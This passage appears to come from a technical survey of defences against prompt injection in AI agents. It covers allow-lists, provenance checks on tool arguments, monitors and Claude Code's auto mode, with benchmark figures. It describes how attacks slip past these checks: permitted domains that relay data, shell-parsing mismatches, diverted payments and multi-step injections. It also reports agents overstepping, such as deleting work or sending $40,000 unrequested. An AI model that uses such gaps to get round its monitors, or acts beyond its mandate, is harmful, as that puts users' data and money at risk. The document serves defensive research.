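A list of permitted sites for displayed content closes this route. The application can remove unlisted addresses before it shows the answer, or give the browser a content security policy, a set of rules about where a page may load things from. Either way, the browser sends nothing automatically to an unlisted site, provided the check happens before the answer is displayed. Links are harder to restrict than images, because few answers need images, while an assistant that searches the web is supposed to point to pages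 nobody has listed. The application can show an unlisted link as plain text, or ask the user before opening it, and the link keeps most of its usefulness.

An attack can still make an agent mislead the user, even when a monitor blocks its tool calls. In the FORGE tests, once the scoring excluded attacks whose calls the monitor had blocked entirely, the few remaining successes all concerned what the agent told the user.

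An allow-list's reliability also depends on how people manage it. Salesforce, which makes business software, has a "Trusted URLs" list that also governs its AI agents. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that one wildcard entry can cover many addresses under a domain, and that each entry applies to the customer's whole organisation, not only its agents. Someone who adds a site for an unrelated web page may therefore also give agents another place to send data.

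### How lists have failed in products

A site can belong to a trusted company and still pass data to strangers. The security company Varonis found that, in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, a permitted Microsoft service could relay a user's data to an outsider. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* dates the disclosure to 15 June 2026, and The Next Web reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known malicious use. Microsoft rated its severity as medium, partly because the victim had to click a link. Whoever writes an allow-list has to consider what each site lets the public do, as well as who owns it. Many large services host uploads, forward requests or redirect visitors, so allowing one exact address is safer than allowing a whole domain.

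Allowed commands can likewise do more than the list's author intended. OSV's *CVE-2025-55284* (18 August 2025) records that the default list of safe commands in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was broad enough to let an injection read a file and send its contents out. According to stack.watch's *Claude Code &lt;=1.0.3*, Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.4 and updated most users automatically. Commands on the list could run without the user's approval, so the mistake removed a human check as well as an automatic one.

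Two other cases resemble the mismatch that Adversa found, where the checker and the shell treat the same text differently. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (December 2025) describes errors in how Claude Code interpreted shell commands. Until version 1.0.93 fixed them, these errors let some commands past a check meant to allow only reading. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708* reports that Cursor, an AI code editor, ran some commands built into the shell even when they weren't on the user's allow-list. GCVE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) gives the publication date as 14 January, and version 2.3 contains the fix. Both records describe injection as a way to exploit the flaw. Unlike a classifier's mistakes, which vary with the wording of an attack, a parsing error in a deterministic check can be exploited every time until someone fixes it.

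An entry can also be correct when someone adds it and become dangerous later. Salesforce's list for its Agentforce agents still included a domain whose registration had expired, so customer data could leave by a permitted route. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and began enforcing its Trusted URLs list for agents on 8 September, and the case became public on 25 September. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Salesforce also regained control of the expired domain. Enforcement alone would not have been enough, because the list would still have allowed that domain. Companies routinely let domains lapse, so each entry needs an owner and a review date.

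## Checking arguments and where their values came from

Within-tool hijacking changes an argument of a permitted tool, such as the recipient, the amount, a file path or a web address. The diverted bill payment is an example.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) measured how often AgentDojo's attacks can work this way by comparing the tool calls each user task requires with those each attack requires. In 85 of the 629 cases, the attack needs only tools that the user's task already uses. The share is highest in banking, at 42 of 144. In another 20 cases, mostly in travel, the attack has no malicious tool call. The two groups together make up 17% of the suite, the same share that Debenedetti and colleagues reported.

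### One payment, three checks

Suppose the bill is for $100, payable to account A, and the stranger's message gives account B. If the injection works, the agent proposes `send_money(recipient = B, amount = 100)`.

1. A list of tool names accepts the call, because `send_money` is on the list.
2. A format check accepts it too. Account B is a well-formed account number, and $100 is under the payment limit.
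3. A provenance check refuses it. The user asked the agent to pay the bill, so the recipient has to come from the bill, and account B appears only in the message.

The format check and the provenance check both check arguments, but only the provenance check depends on the task. It needs a rule about which source may supply which argument, and a record, kept outside the model, of what each tool returned. The software looks for the value in that record rather than relying on the agent's account of where it found the value, because the injection may have influenced that account.

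### How ToolFence turns a request into permissions

ToolFence uses language models to write the permissions and ordinary code to apply them. For the bill, it works roughly as follows.

1. A model sorts the available tools by effect, such as reading, sending messages, moving money or deleting, and marks their sensitive arguments. It works from descriptions that the operator controls, so an attacker can't change the rules by tampering with a third party's tool description.
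2. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model call turns the user's request into a small set of permissions. Each permission names a tool, its effect, the number of times the agent may use it and the permitted source of each argument.
3. The agent works as usual. The software stores every tool output as evidence, including the stranger's message. Evidence can supply a value that an existing permission calls for, but it can't create a permission.
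4. When the agent proposes a call, code compares it with the permissions. No model takes part in this check.
5. If the call passes, the software reserves one use before running it. A successful payment spends that use, so an identical second payment fails. If the software can't tell whether the payment went through, the use stays reserved.

An argument can have one of three kinds of source. A *fixed* value has to match the user's request or a trusted record exactly. A *derived* value has to appear in the output of a particular tool call, and the check fails if that call hasn't happened yet. A *free* value, such as the wording of a note, can be anything. The permission for the bill would look like this:

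pay = (`send_money`, financial, recipient from the bill, amount from the bill, uses = 1)

The check in step 4 is a conjunction, so one failed condition is enough to block the call:

allow = right stage of the task ∧ right tool and effect ∧ every argument matches its source ∧ uses left > 0

Li and colleagues write these rules as a Petri net, a formal model in which tokens sit in places and a step can happen only when the right tokens are present. Permissions and evidence sit in separate places, and no step turns evidence into a permission.

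The first set of permissions will often be incomplete. If a user asks the agent to reply to an email with a file from a cloud drive, the agent may need a search that those permissions don't cover. ToolFence sends such a call to a second model, which can add a permission if the user's request supports it. This reviewer is instructed to refuse when the agent has made up a sensitive value, such as a recipient. After an approval, the agent has to propose the call again, and the call is checked like any other. ToolFence also stores the general form of approved permissions, without their values, so it doesn't need a new review each time.

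### Who writes the rules, and which sources count

CaMeL and Progent, both from 2025, also check calls in code, as does ROPE. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ROPE against the other two.

| System | Who writes the rules | What it tracks | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A model turns the request into a program, and set policies govern the tools | The source and permitted readers of every value | Steps outside the program, and values that break a policy |
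| Progent | A model, for each task, or a person by hand | Tool names and argument values | Calls that break the task's rules |
| ROPE | A model drafts default rules for people to review, and a model adapts them to each request | Whether a value appears in a trusted source | Actions with a sensitive value that its rule doesn't accept |
| ToolFence | A model, for each task, with a reviewer that can add permissions | The source of each value, the stage of the task and the number of uses | Calls that fail any of these conditions |

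ToolFence and ROPE would treat the bill itself differently. ToolFence can accept the file as a source because the user named it, so the genuine payment goes through, but an account number that an attacker put in the bill could pass too. ROPE trusts only the user's request and identity, content from an authenticated sender whom the user named, and protected fields in the user's own records. A file has no authenticated author, so ROPE doesn't accept a payee from it. In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it, and ROPE blocks the genuine payment. ToolFence's approach suits a bill that the user saved from a known supplier, while ROPE's is better if a stranger could have written or edited the bill.

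Progent's rules can restrict an argument's value but don't track its source, which is a problem when the user's request doesn't contain the value. Yu and colleagues reran the automatic version of Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Progent cut attack success from 46.5% to 5.6%, but 16 attacks still succeeded, 12 of them in two bill-paying tasks. In both tasks, the user asked the agent to pay a bill but didn't give the account number, so a policy based on the request couldn't specify the correct account and allowed the attacker's.

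Yu and colleagues avoid this in their system, NOMOS, by writing the rules from a company policy instead of from each request. The agent may pay only accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history. In 288 cases, no attack reached its goal, but the rule also blocked payment of the legitimate bill, because its account number appears only in the file.

ROPE adapts its rules to the request, which accounts for much of its advantage. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 46.7% to 36.7%. When Ma and colleagues required every value to come from the request, the agent completed 18.3% of harmless tasks. When they accepted any value found in the environment, it completed 35.0%, but attack success was 30.6%.

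### Four monitors, from loose to strict

How a developer writes an argument check matters as much as having one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) compares four monitors on 13 tasks. The loosest checks only tool names. The next two check arguments, one simply and one with protection against values written in misleading ways, such as an extra recipient in a list or a number written as text. The strictest ties each permission to the task and restricts where confidential data can go.

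The first test ran 33 attack variants through each monitor, without a language model. All 33 would have caused harm if nothing had stopped them. The second test used real agents with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 156 attacked episodes for each combination of model and defence.

| Monitor | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks carried out, 1.5B model | Attacks carried out, 7B model |
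|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 66% | 86% |
| Tool names | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With the strictest monitor in place, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, so its low attack success rates come from blocking calls, not from cautious models. The simple and hardened checks did about equally well with real models because the attacks did not vary how an argument was written. An attacker who varied this could exploit the 12 extra variants that the simple checks admit.

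Aljumaily and colleagues could only simulate that attacker. With up to 25 attempts per campaign, it succeeded in 84.6% of campaigns against the simple checks, 30.8% against the hardened ones and 7.7% against the strictest monitor. These figures depend on assumptions about how often an agent obeys an injection. A test on the 1.5B model contradicted those assumptions, but using the measured rates in the simulation hardly changed the results for the last two monitors.

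The strictest monitor's permissions were identical to the list that the researchers used to judge which actions were authorised, so its near-zero rates are partly a result of the test's design. They show what a monitor can do with a perfect policy, which a real one would lack. Marking outside text and adding a detector stopped every attack on the 7B model, while the strictest monitor did not. However, these attacks were static, so the result is weak evidence for relying on the detector.

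### ToolFence compared with other defences

Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with 11 other defences on four test suites. Besides AgentDojo and AgentLAB, they used Agent Security Bench (ASB), where attacks arrive through tool outputs and the agent's memory, and MCPTox, where they arrive through tool descriptions. The table gives results for ten of the configurations, with Alibaba's Qwen3-max as the agent.

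| Defence | Harmless AgentDojo tasks completed | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, ASB | Attack success, MCPTox | Attack success, AgentLAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 40.2% | 38.1% | 76.3% |
| Spotlighting | 70.1% | 11.2% | 38.1% | 36.2% | 74.4% |
| DataSentinel | 60.1% | 9.2% | 31.3% | 29.4% | 65.1% |
| MELON | 61.4% | 8.3% | 29.1% | 27.2% | 63.4% |
| PromptArmor | 63.2% | 0.8% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 60.3% |
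| Tool filter | 48.3% | 1.5% | 15.2% | 10.1% | 40.4% |
| IPIGuard | 63.5% | 1.8% | 17.2% | 15.1% | 45.4% |
| AttriGuard | 61.2% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 16.4% | 38.1% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 29.4% |

PromptArmor uses a general language model to find and remove injections before the agent reads the text. IPIGuard plans the agent's tool calls in advance. AttriGuard reruns the agent with less influence from outside text to see whether it still proposes the same call.

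On AgentDojo, the best detector is almost as good as ToolFence, with an attack success rate of 0.8% compared with 0%. The gap is much wider on the other suites. Part of the gap on MCPTox arises because a detector that screens only tool outputs never receives the poisoned tool descriptions. AgentLAB is the better comparison for prompt injection. PromptArmor reduced attack success there only from 76.3% to 60.3%, while ToolFence reduced it to 29.4%.

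ToolFence had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in all 15 combinations of suite and agent model that the team could run. But the team also developed ToolFence, and none of the attacks adapted to it. The AgentLAB attacks had been revised against a different model, and the team reused them unchanged. A determined attacker would probably target the reviewer, because it is a language model and can add permissions.

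Tests that removed one component at a time give a better idea of why ToolFence works. They used Llama-3.3-70B on ASB.

| Version | Attack success | Attacked tasks completed | Time, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 1.0× |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 1.8× |
| Without checks on argument sources | 24.0% | 45.0% | 1.7× |
| Without permissions added during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% | 1.5× |
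| A model judges every call instead | 7.0% | 42.0% | 3.6× |

The argument checks provide much of the security. Removing them raises the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0% and barely increases the number of tasks the agent completes. Adding permissions during the task mainly keeps the agent useful. Without that step, the agent completes fewer tasks under attack than an agent with no defence, because the original permissions don't cover everything it needs.

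Ma and colleagues tested ROPE against an adaptive attacker, a program that revised each injection over six rounds against the running defence. This made almost no difference to the attack success rate. For DRIFT, a defence in which a language model judges whether actions fit the user's intent, the same method raised attack success from 7.1% to 28.5% with one agent model. Six rounds is a light search compared with the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed, but there is reason to expect ROPE to hold up, because its check depends only on the proposed value, the rule and the trusted text, and rewording the injection changes none of these.

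### What a check on actions can't catch

**False content in a permitted action.** All 14 attacks that got past the strictest monitor in the real-model runs came from one task. The agent had permission to write a report on pressure readings, and the injection made it write something false. The tool and the destination were correct, so the monitor allowed the action. Aljumaily and colleagues counted such an attack only if the report contained the attacker's exact phrase, so the true number may be higher.

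Ma and colleagues examined all 51 cases in which a static attack succeeded against ROPE across AgentDojo and AgentDyn. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague whom the user had named. In another 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, such as recommending the attacker's hotel, and involved no tool call.

A person could review permitted messages and reports whenever the agent has read outside text. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, this cut the average harm done by a fully compromised model from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. It required about one approval request for every two harmless tasks. But a simulated reviewer without a monitor eventually approved a severe action in every episode, because the attacker could keep asking. No real reviewers took part, so these results show at most that review shouldn't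 replace the monitor.

**A wrong value from a trusted source.** In one banking task, the user's request gives the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence accepts the payment because the number came from the user. In a separate test of its permission rules, ToolFence wrongly allowed five unauthorised calls out of 285, and all five came from this task. A provenance check shows where a value came from but doesn't show whether someone deceived the user. Calling the landlord on a known phone number would help more than a stricter rule.

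The same problem arises when the user tells the agent to take a sensitive value from text that an attacker can write. If the rule doesn't restrict that value, both the genuine and false versions pass, which explains the other seven successful attacks on ROPE. A rule that rejects values from that source blocks the genuine version along with the false one.

A value can also be genuine but wrong for the task. NOMOS allows payments to anyone in the transaction history. In 8 of its 288 attacked cases, the agent responded to an injection by paying a known contact instead of the attacker. With Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 cases. In one of them, the user had only asked a question, and the agent sent $40,000 in four instalments. The attacker received nothing, so the benchmark recorded no successful attack, but the user would have lost control of the money. Limiting payments to the number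 the user requested would have blocked these calls.

**Harm spread over many permitted steps.** AgentLAB's attackers plant several pieces of text that each look reasonable, such as a false option in search results followed by a calendar entry that seems to confirm it. The harmful action then looks like a necessary part of the task when the agent proposes it. Li and colleagues report that ToolFence's reviewer can then approve a permission that is too broad. Attacks still succeeded 20.1% of the time with GPT-4.1-mini, 29.4% with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama-3.3-70B.

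But long attacks don't always defeat provenance checks. When ROPE was tested on one type of AgentLAB attack in banking, Slack and travel tasks, no attacks succeeded with any of three agent models, compared with up to 71.0% without a defence. In those attacks, the harmful call still needed a value that appeared only in the attacker's text, and ROPE has no reviewer that can add permissions partway through. This result isn't directly comparable with ToolFence's, because the ToolFence test mainly used office tasks. Together, they suggest that the risk is greatest when each value in a long attack is legitimate, or when a model can relax the rules along the way.

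### What the checks cost

A provenance check blocks legitimate work when the agent has to find a value in text that the rules classify as untrusted. Yu and colleagues compared this effect across AgentDojo's four settings, using a one-page security policy for each.

| Setting | Attack success, without → with NOMOS | Harmless tasks completed, without → with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
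| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The losses are largest where users ask the agent to act on people, channels or links it finds by reading. A Slack assistant that fails six out of seven harmless tasks isn't usable, however secure it is. The small losses in travel and banking could be due to chance, since there were only 20 and 16 tasks in those settings.

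ROPE's failures follow the same pattern. Across all its tests without attacks, the agents failed 215 of 411 tasks, but ROPE had refused a call in only 96 of those failures. In 83 of the 96, the legitimate value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. Another ten failed because the agent had reworded a value, such as an event's title, so that it no longer matched the source.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Yu and colleagues cite losses of 3 to 32 percentage points in CaMeL's main tests, depending on the model. In the ToolFence comparison, completion fell by 23.2 points with Qwen3-max. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn. CaMeL writes its program before the agent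 has read anything, which suits tasks with predictable steps, but AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to change its plan.

This kind of loss largely disappears if a trusted record already contains the right values. The gate in *NetInjectBench* that let through every approved network change compared each proposal with an approval record of the device, the exact change and the permitted time. It also stopped all 240 attacks, while the fixed allow-list let 5% through because some attacks only needed to read sensitive information. Each scenario had a single step, and the result depends on attackers being unable to alter the approval record. A company could check bills against its list of verified supplier accounts in the same way.

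**Delay.** Checking a value in code takes almost no time (about three microseconds per decision in NOMOS). The delay comes from language models that write programs, plan permissions or review missing ones. On 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, the average time per task was 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL, which calls models repeatedly to write and correct its program and to process untrusted text. ToolFence was only slightly slower than PromptArmor, a good detector, which took 9.5 seconds.

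Having a model write the policy saves work, but some of the rules it produces don't function. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn an airline's written policy into rules, 29 of the 79 candidate rules had structural defects, as did 7 of 53 for a retailer. One retail rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the tools needed to log in. Simple checks in code found these errors by comparing each rule with the tools' descriptions.

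A defective rule can also fail to block anything. One rule checked an argument called "recipient", but the model had applied it to tools that have no argument of that name, including an email tool that uses "recipients", so it had no effect on them. In the Slack setting, this kind of mismatch let attacks through in 15 of 105 cases. Correcting it stopped all of them, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, which means the earlier completion rate had depended partly on the broken rule.

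The choice of model also affects the policy. ROPE normally uses Claude Opus 4.8 to adapt its default rules to each request, and across 60 AgentDyn tasks this model loosened two rules. Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and attack success rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. When Ma and colleagues allowed the model only to tighten the default rules, attack success fell to zero with every model they tried. But with the cheaper models, the agent then completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of harmless tasks, compared with 36.7% under the original setup. Someone who knows the work still has to decide which sources the agent may trust, and revise that decision when the tools or suppliers change.

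## What happens when both filters are used together

When a guardrail classifier and a check on tool calls protect the same agent, an attack has to get past both. How much the second filter adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first.

### How misses combine

If the first filter misses a share m₁ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

missed by both = m₁ × (the second filter's miss rate on attacks that passed the first)

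Suppose each filter misses 10% of attacks when tested alone. If their misses are independent, the second filter also misses 10% of what the first let through, so 1% of attacks get past both. If the two filters miss exactly the same attacks, 10% still get through. Testing the filters separately doesn't show where in this range a system falls.

Using both filters helps because they often fail for different reasons. A classifier tends to miss unfamiliar wording, while an allow-list of tool names misses attacks that need only permitted tools. But an attacker can write an injection that exploits both weaknesses. A polite note about a supplier's new bank account looks like ordinary business mail and needs only a permitted payment tool, so it may well pass both filters. It is therefore more reasonable to assume that the filters fail independently against mass-produced injections than against an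 attacker who has studied the system. Such an attacker can revise a text against several detectors as well as against one.

Combining filters also raises or lowers the false-alarm rate, depending on the rule used to combine them. The table is based on the assumption that each filter misses 10% of attacks, flags 1% of harmless steps and errs independently of the other.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless steps blocked |
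|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 10% | 1% |
| Block if either filter flags | 1% | 2% |
| Block only if both flag | 19% | 0.01% |

### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds despite both filters with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, that is 9.6% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 87% after 200. Two filters that together stop 99% of malicious emails could therefore still fail against an attacker who can send hundreds.

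Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some targets are much harder than others. A July 2026 test of Claude Opus 5 shows how far the formula can be off. Anthropic reports that an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the agent operated a graphical interface. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. If every attempt had had that same chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

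An adaptive attacker, however, learns from earlier attempts and is more likely to succeed on the fiftieth than on the first, so a low success rate for first attempts can understate the risk. A test should therefore report both the share of attempts that succeed, which is closer to the risk from one stray injection, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, which is closer to the risk from someone who keeps trying.

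### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, is the best-documented product that combines the two kinds of filter. It replaces most requests for the user's approval with automated checks. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

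Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026.

1. When a tool returns text, a probe scans it for signs of an injection. If it finds any, the software adds a warning and passes the text on to the agent.
2. The agent proposes a tool call. If the tool is on a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, the call runs at once. Users can add rules of their own.
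3. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
4. Every other call goes to a reviewing model. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast first stage answers yes or no, and a slower second stage reasons about the calls that the first one flags.
5. If the second stage also objects, the software blocks the call and gives the agent the reason, so it can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

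The list in step 2 is looser than an ordinary allow-list, which would refuse any call not on it. Here, a model judges those calls instead. Both of auto mode's main layers are therefore models that can misjudge, and neither gives the guarantee of a deterministic check.

Users' own rules could also have left a large gap in protection. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. These rules often covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Auto mode suspends rules that Anthropic recognises as this broad, but the company says its list of them will always be incomplete.

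The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software removes the tool outputs and the agent's explanations of its reasons. An injection in a web page therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and a hijacked agent can't give the reviewer reasons to approve its actions. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to send the project's secret keys to an outside address. The reviewer never receives the file, but it can still reject the transfer because the user didn't ask for one.

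This removes one important reason for the two layers to fail together, since the same persuasive wording can't get past both. It also removes the record of where information came from. Anthropic concedes that if the agent acts on a job number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't determine whether the number came from a legitimate lookup. A reviewer built this way would have the same problem with the diverted bill, because it would have the user's request to pay a bill but not the document that supplied the account number.

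### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewing model on three sets of actions.

| Version | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 | Overeager actions missed, of 52 | Synthetic data-theft attempts missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The two stages follow the "block only if both flag" rule. The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first had caught. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because auto mode is meant to run for hours without interruption. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 harmless calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent. After each one, the agent usually has to retry.

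The 17% miss rate comes from 52 cases in real sessions where Claude went further than the user wanted, for instance by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. Nobody was attacking the agent, so the figure doesn't measure missed injections. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out are closer to what an attacker wants, and many used disguised commands, but no attacker revised them after a block.

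In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. An injection could exploit the same weakness if the attacker's goal were close enough to the user's request.

Anthropic later gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. It also added a category of actions, including sending code or secrets outside, that the reviewer is supposed to refuse even when the user asks for them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that after these changes, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access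 to, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

### Human approval compared with automated review

The usual alternative to auto mode is to ask the user before each risky action. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. A controlled study by Anthropic suggests that users are often careless when they approve requests, though the 97% figure alone doesn't show this, because most requests are probably harmless.

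A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

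The study also measures how often its two filters, auto mode and human approval, miss the same commands, which few tests do. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people refused six that auto mode had allowed. This means both filters stopped 137 commands, and 110 got past both.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

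If auto mode and the people had missed commands independently, about 100 commands would have got past both. The actual number is only slightly higher, but the people did noticeably worse on the commands that auto mode allowed, where they were most needed. They refused 5% of those commands, compared with 15% of the ones auto mode blocked. Adding a person to auto mode would have cut the missed commands from 116 to 110, but it would have meant all those interruptions.

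The testers worked in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so the study probably understates how carefully people guard their own projects. The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous" and unrelated to prompt injection. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

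Data from real use also suggest that auto mode is safer than manual approval, though this evidence is weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. People who read each request carefully may still do better than auto mode's reviewer, and Anthropic recommends this careful reading for high-stakes changes to live systems.

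### None of 720 attempts, and a later attack that worked

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections specifically. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each against agents using Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three.

This is a good result for the whole system, but it is weak evidence of what the filters added, because the models were already stopping nearly all the attacks. With auto mode off and no approval requests, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers these three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

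The same test is more informative about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, OpenAI's automated approval, so Auto-review cut the success rate by about 70%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the protections in either company's own browser extension.

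None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. If the ten attempts at each scenario tended to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 separate trials, and the rate across similar scenarios could be as high as 4%. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them to get past auto mode.

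Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an attack designed for this one target ran unauthorised code in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

Both results can be right, because Trajectory Labs averaged results over many scenarios with fixed attacks, while Rehberger looked for one attack that worked and then counted how often it did. Adding that attack to the commissioned test as a 73rd scenario, with eight successes in ten attempts, would raise the overall success rate only to 1.1%. But someone facing that attacker would run a risk close to 80%.

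The attack also worked without the agent obeying any malicious instruction, as Willison (2026) notes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, following a reader's comment. The agent took ordinary-looking steps, and the harm came from the environment in which it took them. A probe that looks for instructions detects nothing in such an attack, and a reviewer that judges each command on its text is unlikely to flag it, so the two layers fail together.

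Willison reports that in a few runs the agent noticed something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command that would have stopped it. A false alarm can therefore make an attack worse as well as delay legitimate work.

Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode would stop such a chain. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the company closed Rehberger's report as informative and called auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier. On this account, the real boundary is operating-system isolation and control over which network connections the agent can make.

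### Actions the reviewer never receives, and harm it can't read

A reviewer can't stop an action that never reaches it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for work on software systems. The user's aim was clear, but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe ones.

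Part of the reason is step 3 of the design, which lets the agent edit files inside the project without review. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions. When the usual command for a clean-up task wasn't available, the agent often edited a file to get the same effect, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the unsafe actions in those tasks. Reviewing the edits would have been only a partial fix, because the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions among the 160 it did check. It also blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

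This test deliberately used the cases in which a user's permission is hardest to judge, so its 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% from real sessions. It didn't include injections, but it is relevant to them in one respect, because an attacker who only needs to edit a file inside the project faces the probe and the agent's own resistance, with no second filter.

The other gap is that a command's text may not show everything the command does. For example, a command to build a project may run a script that also deletes the source code. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks of this kind and paired each with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless script.

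In one test, auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the identical command in 3.9% of the matching safe tasks. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. A reviewer that receives the same input in both cases would be expected to block both at the same rate, as in the proof by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. Two other systems that judge text also blocked equal shares of the two groups. Several such reviewers used together would mostly miss the same attacks, and stricter settings would also block more of the safe tasks.

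Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records what changed. It then uses a model to judge whether the user's task justifies those changes. If the model finds them unjustified, Caper restores the earlier state. The table compares Caper with the same reviewing model working without that record.

| What the reviewing model receives | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
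|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

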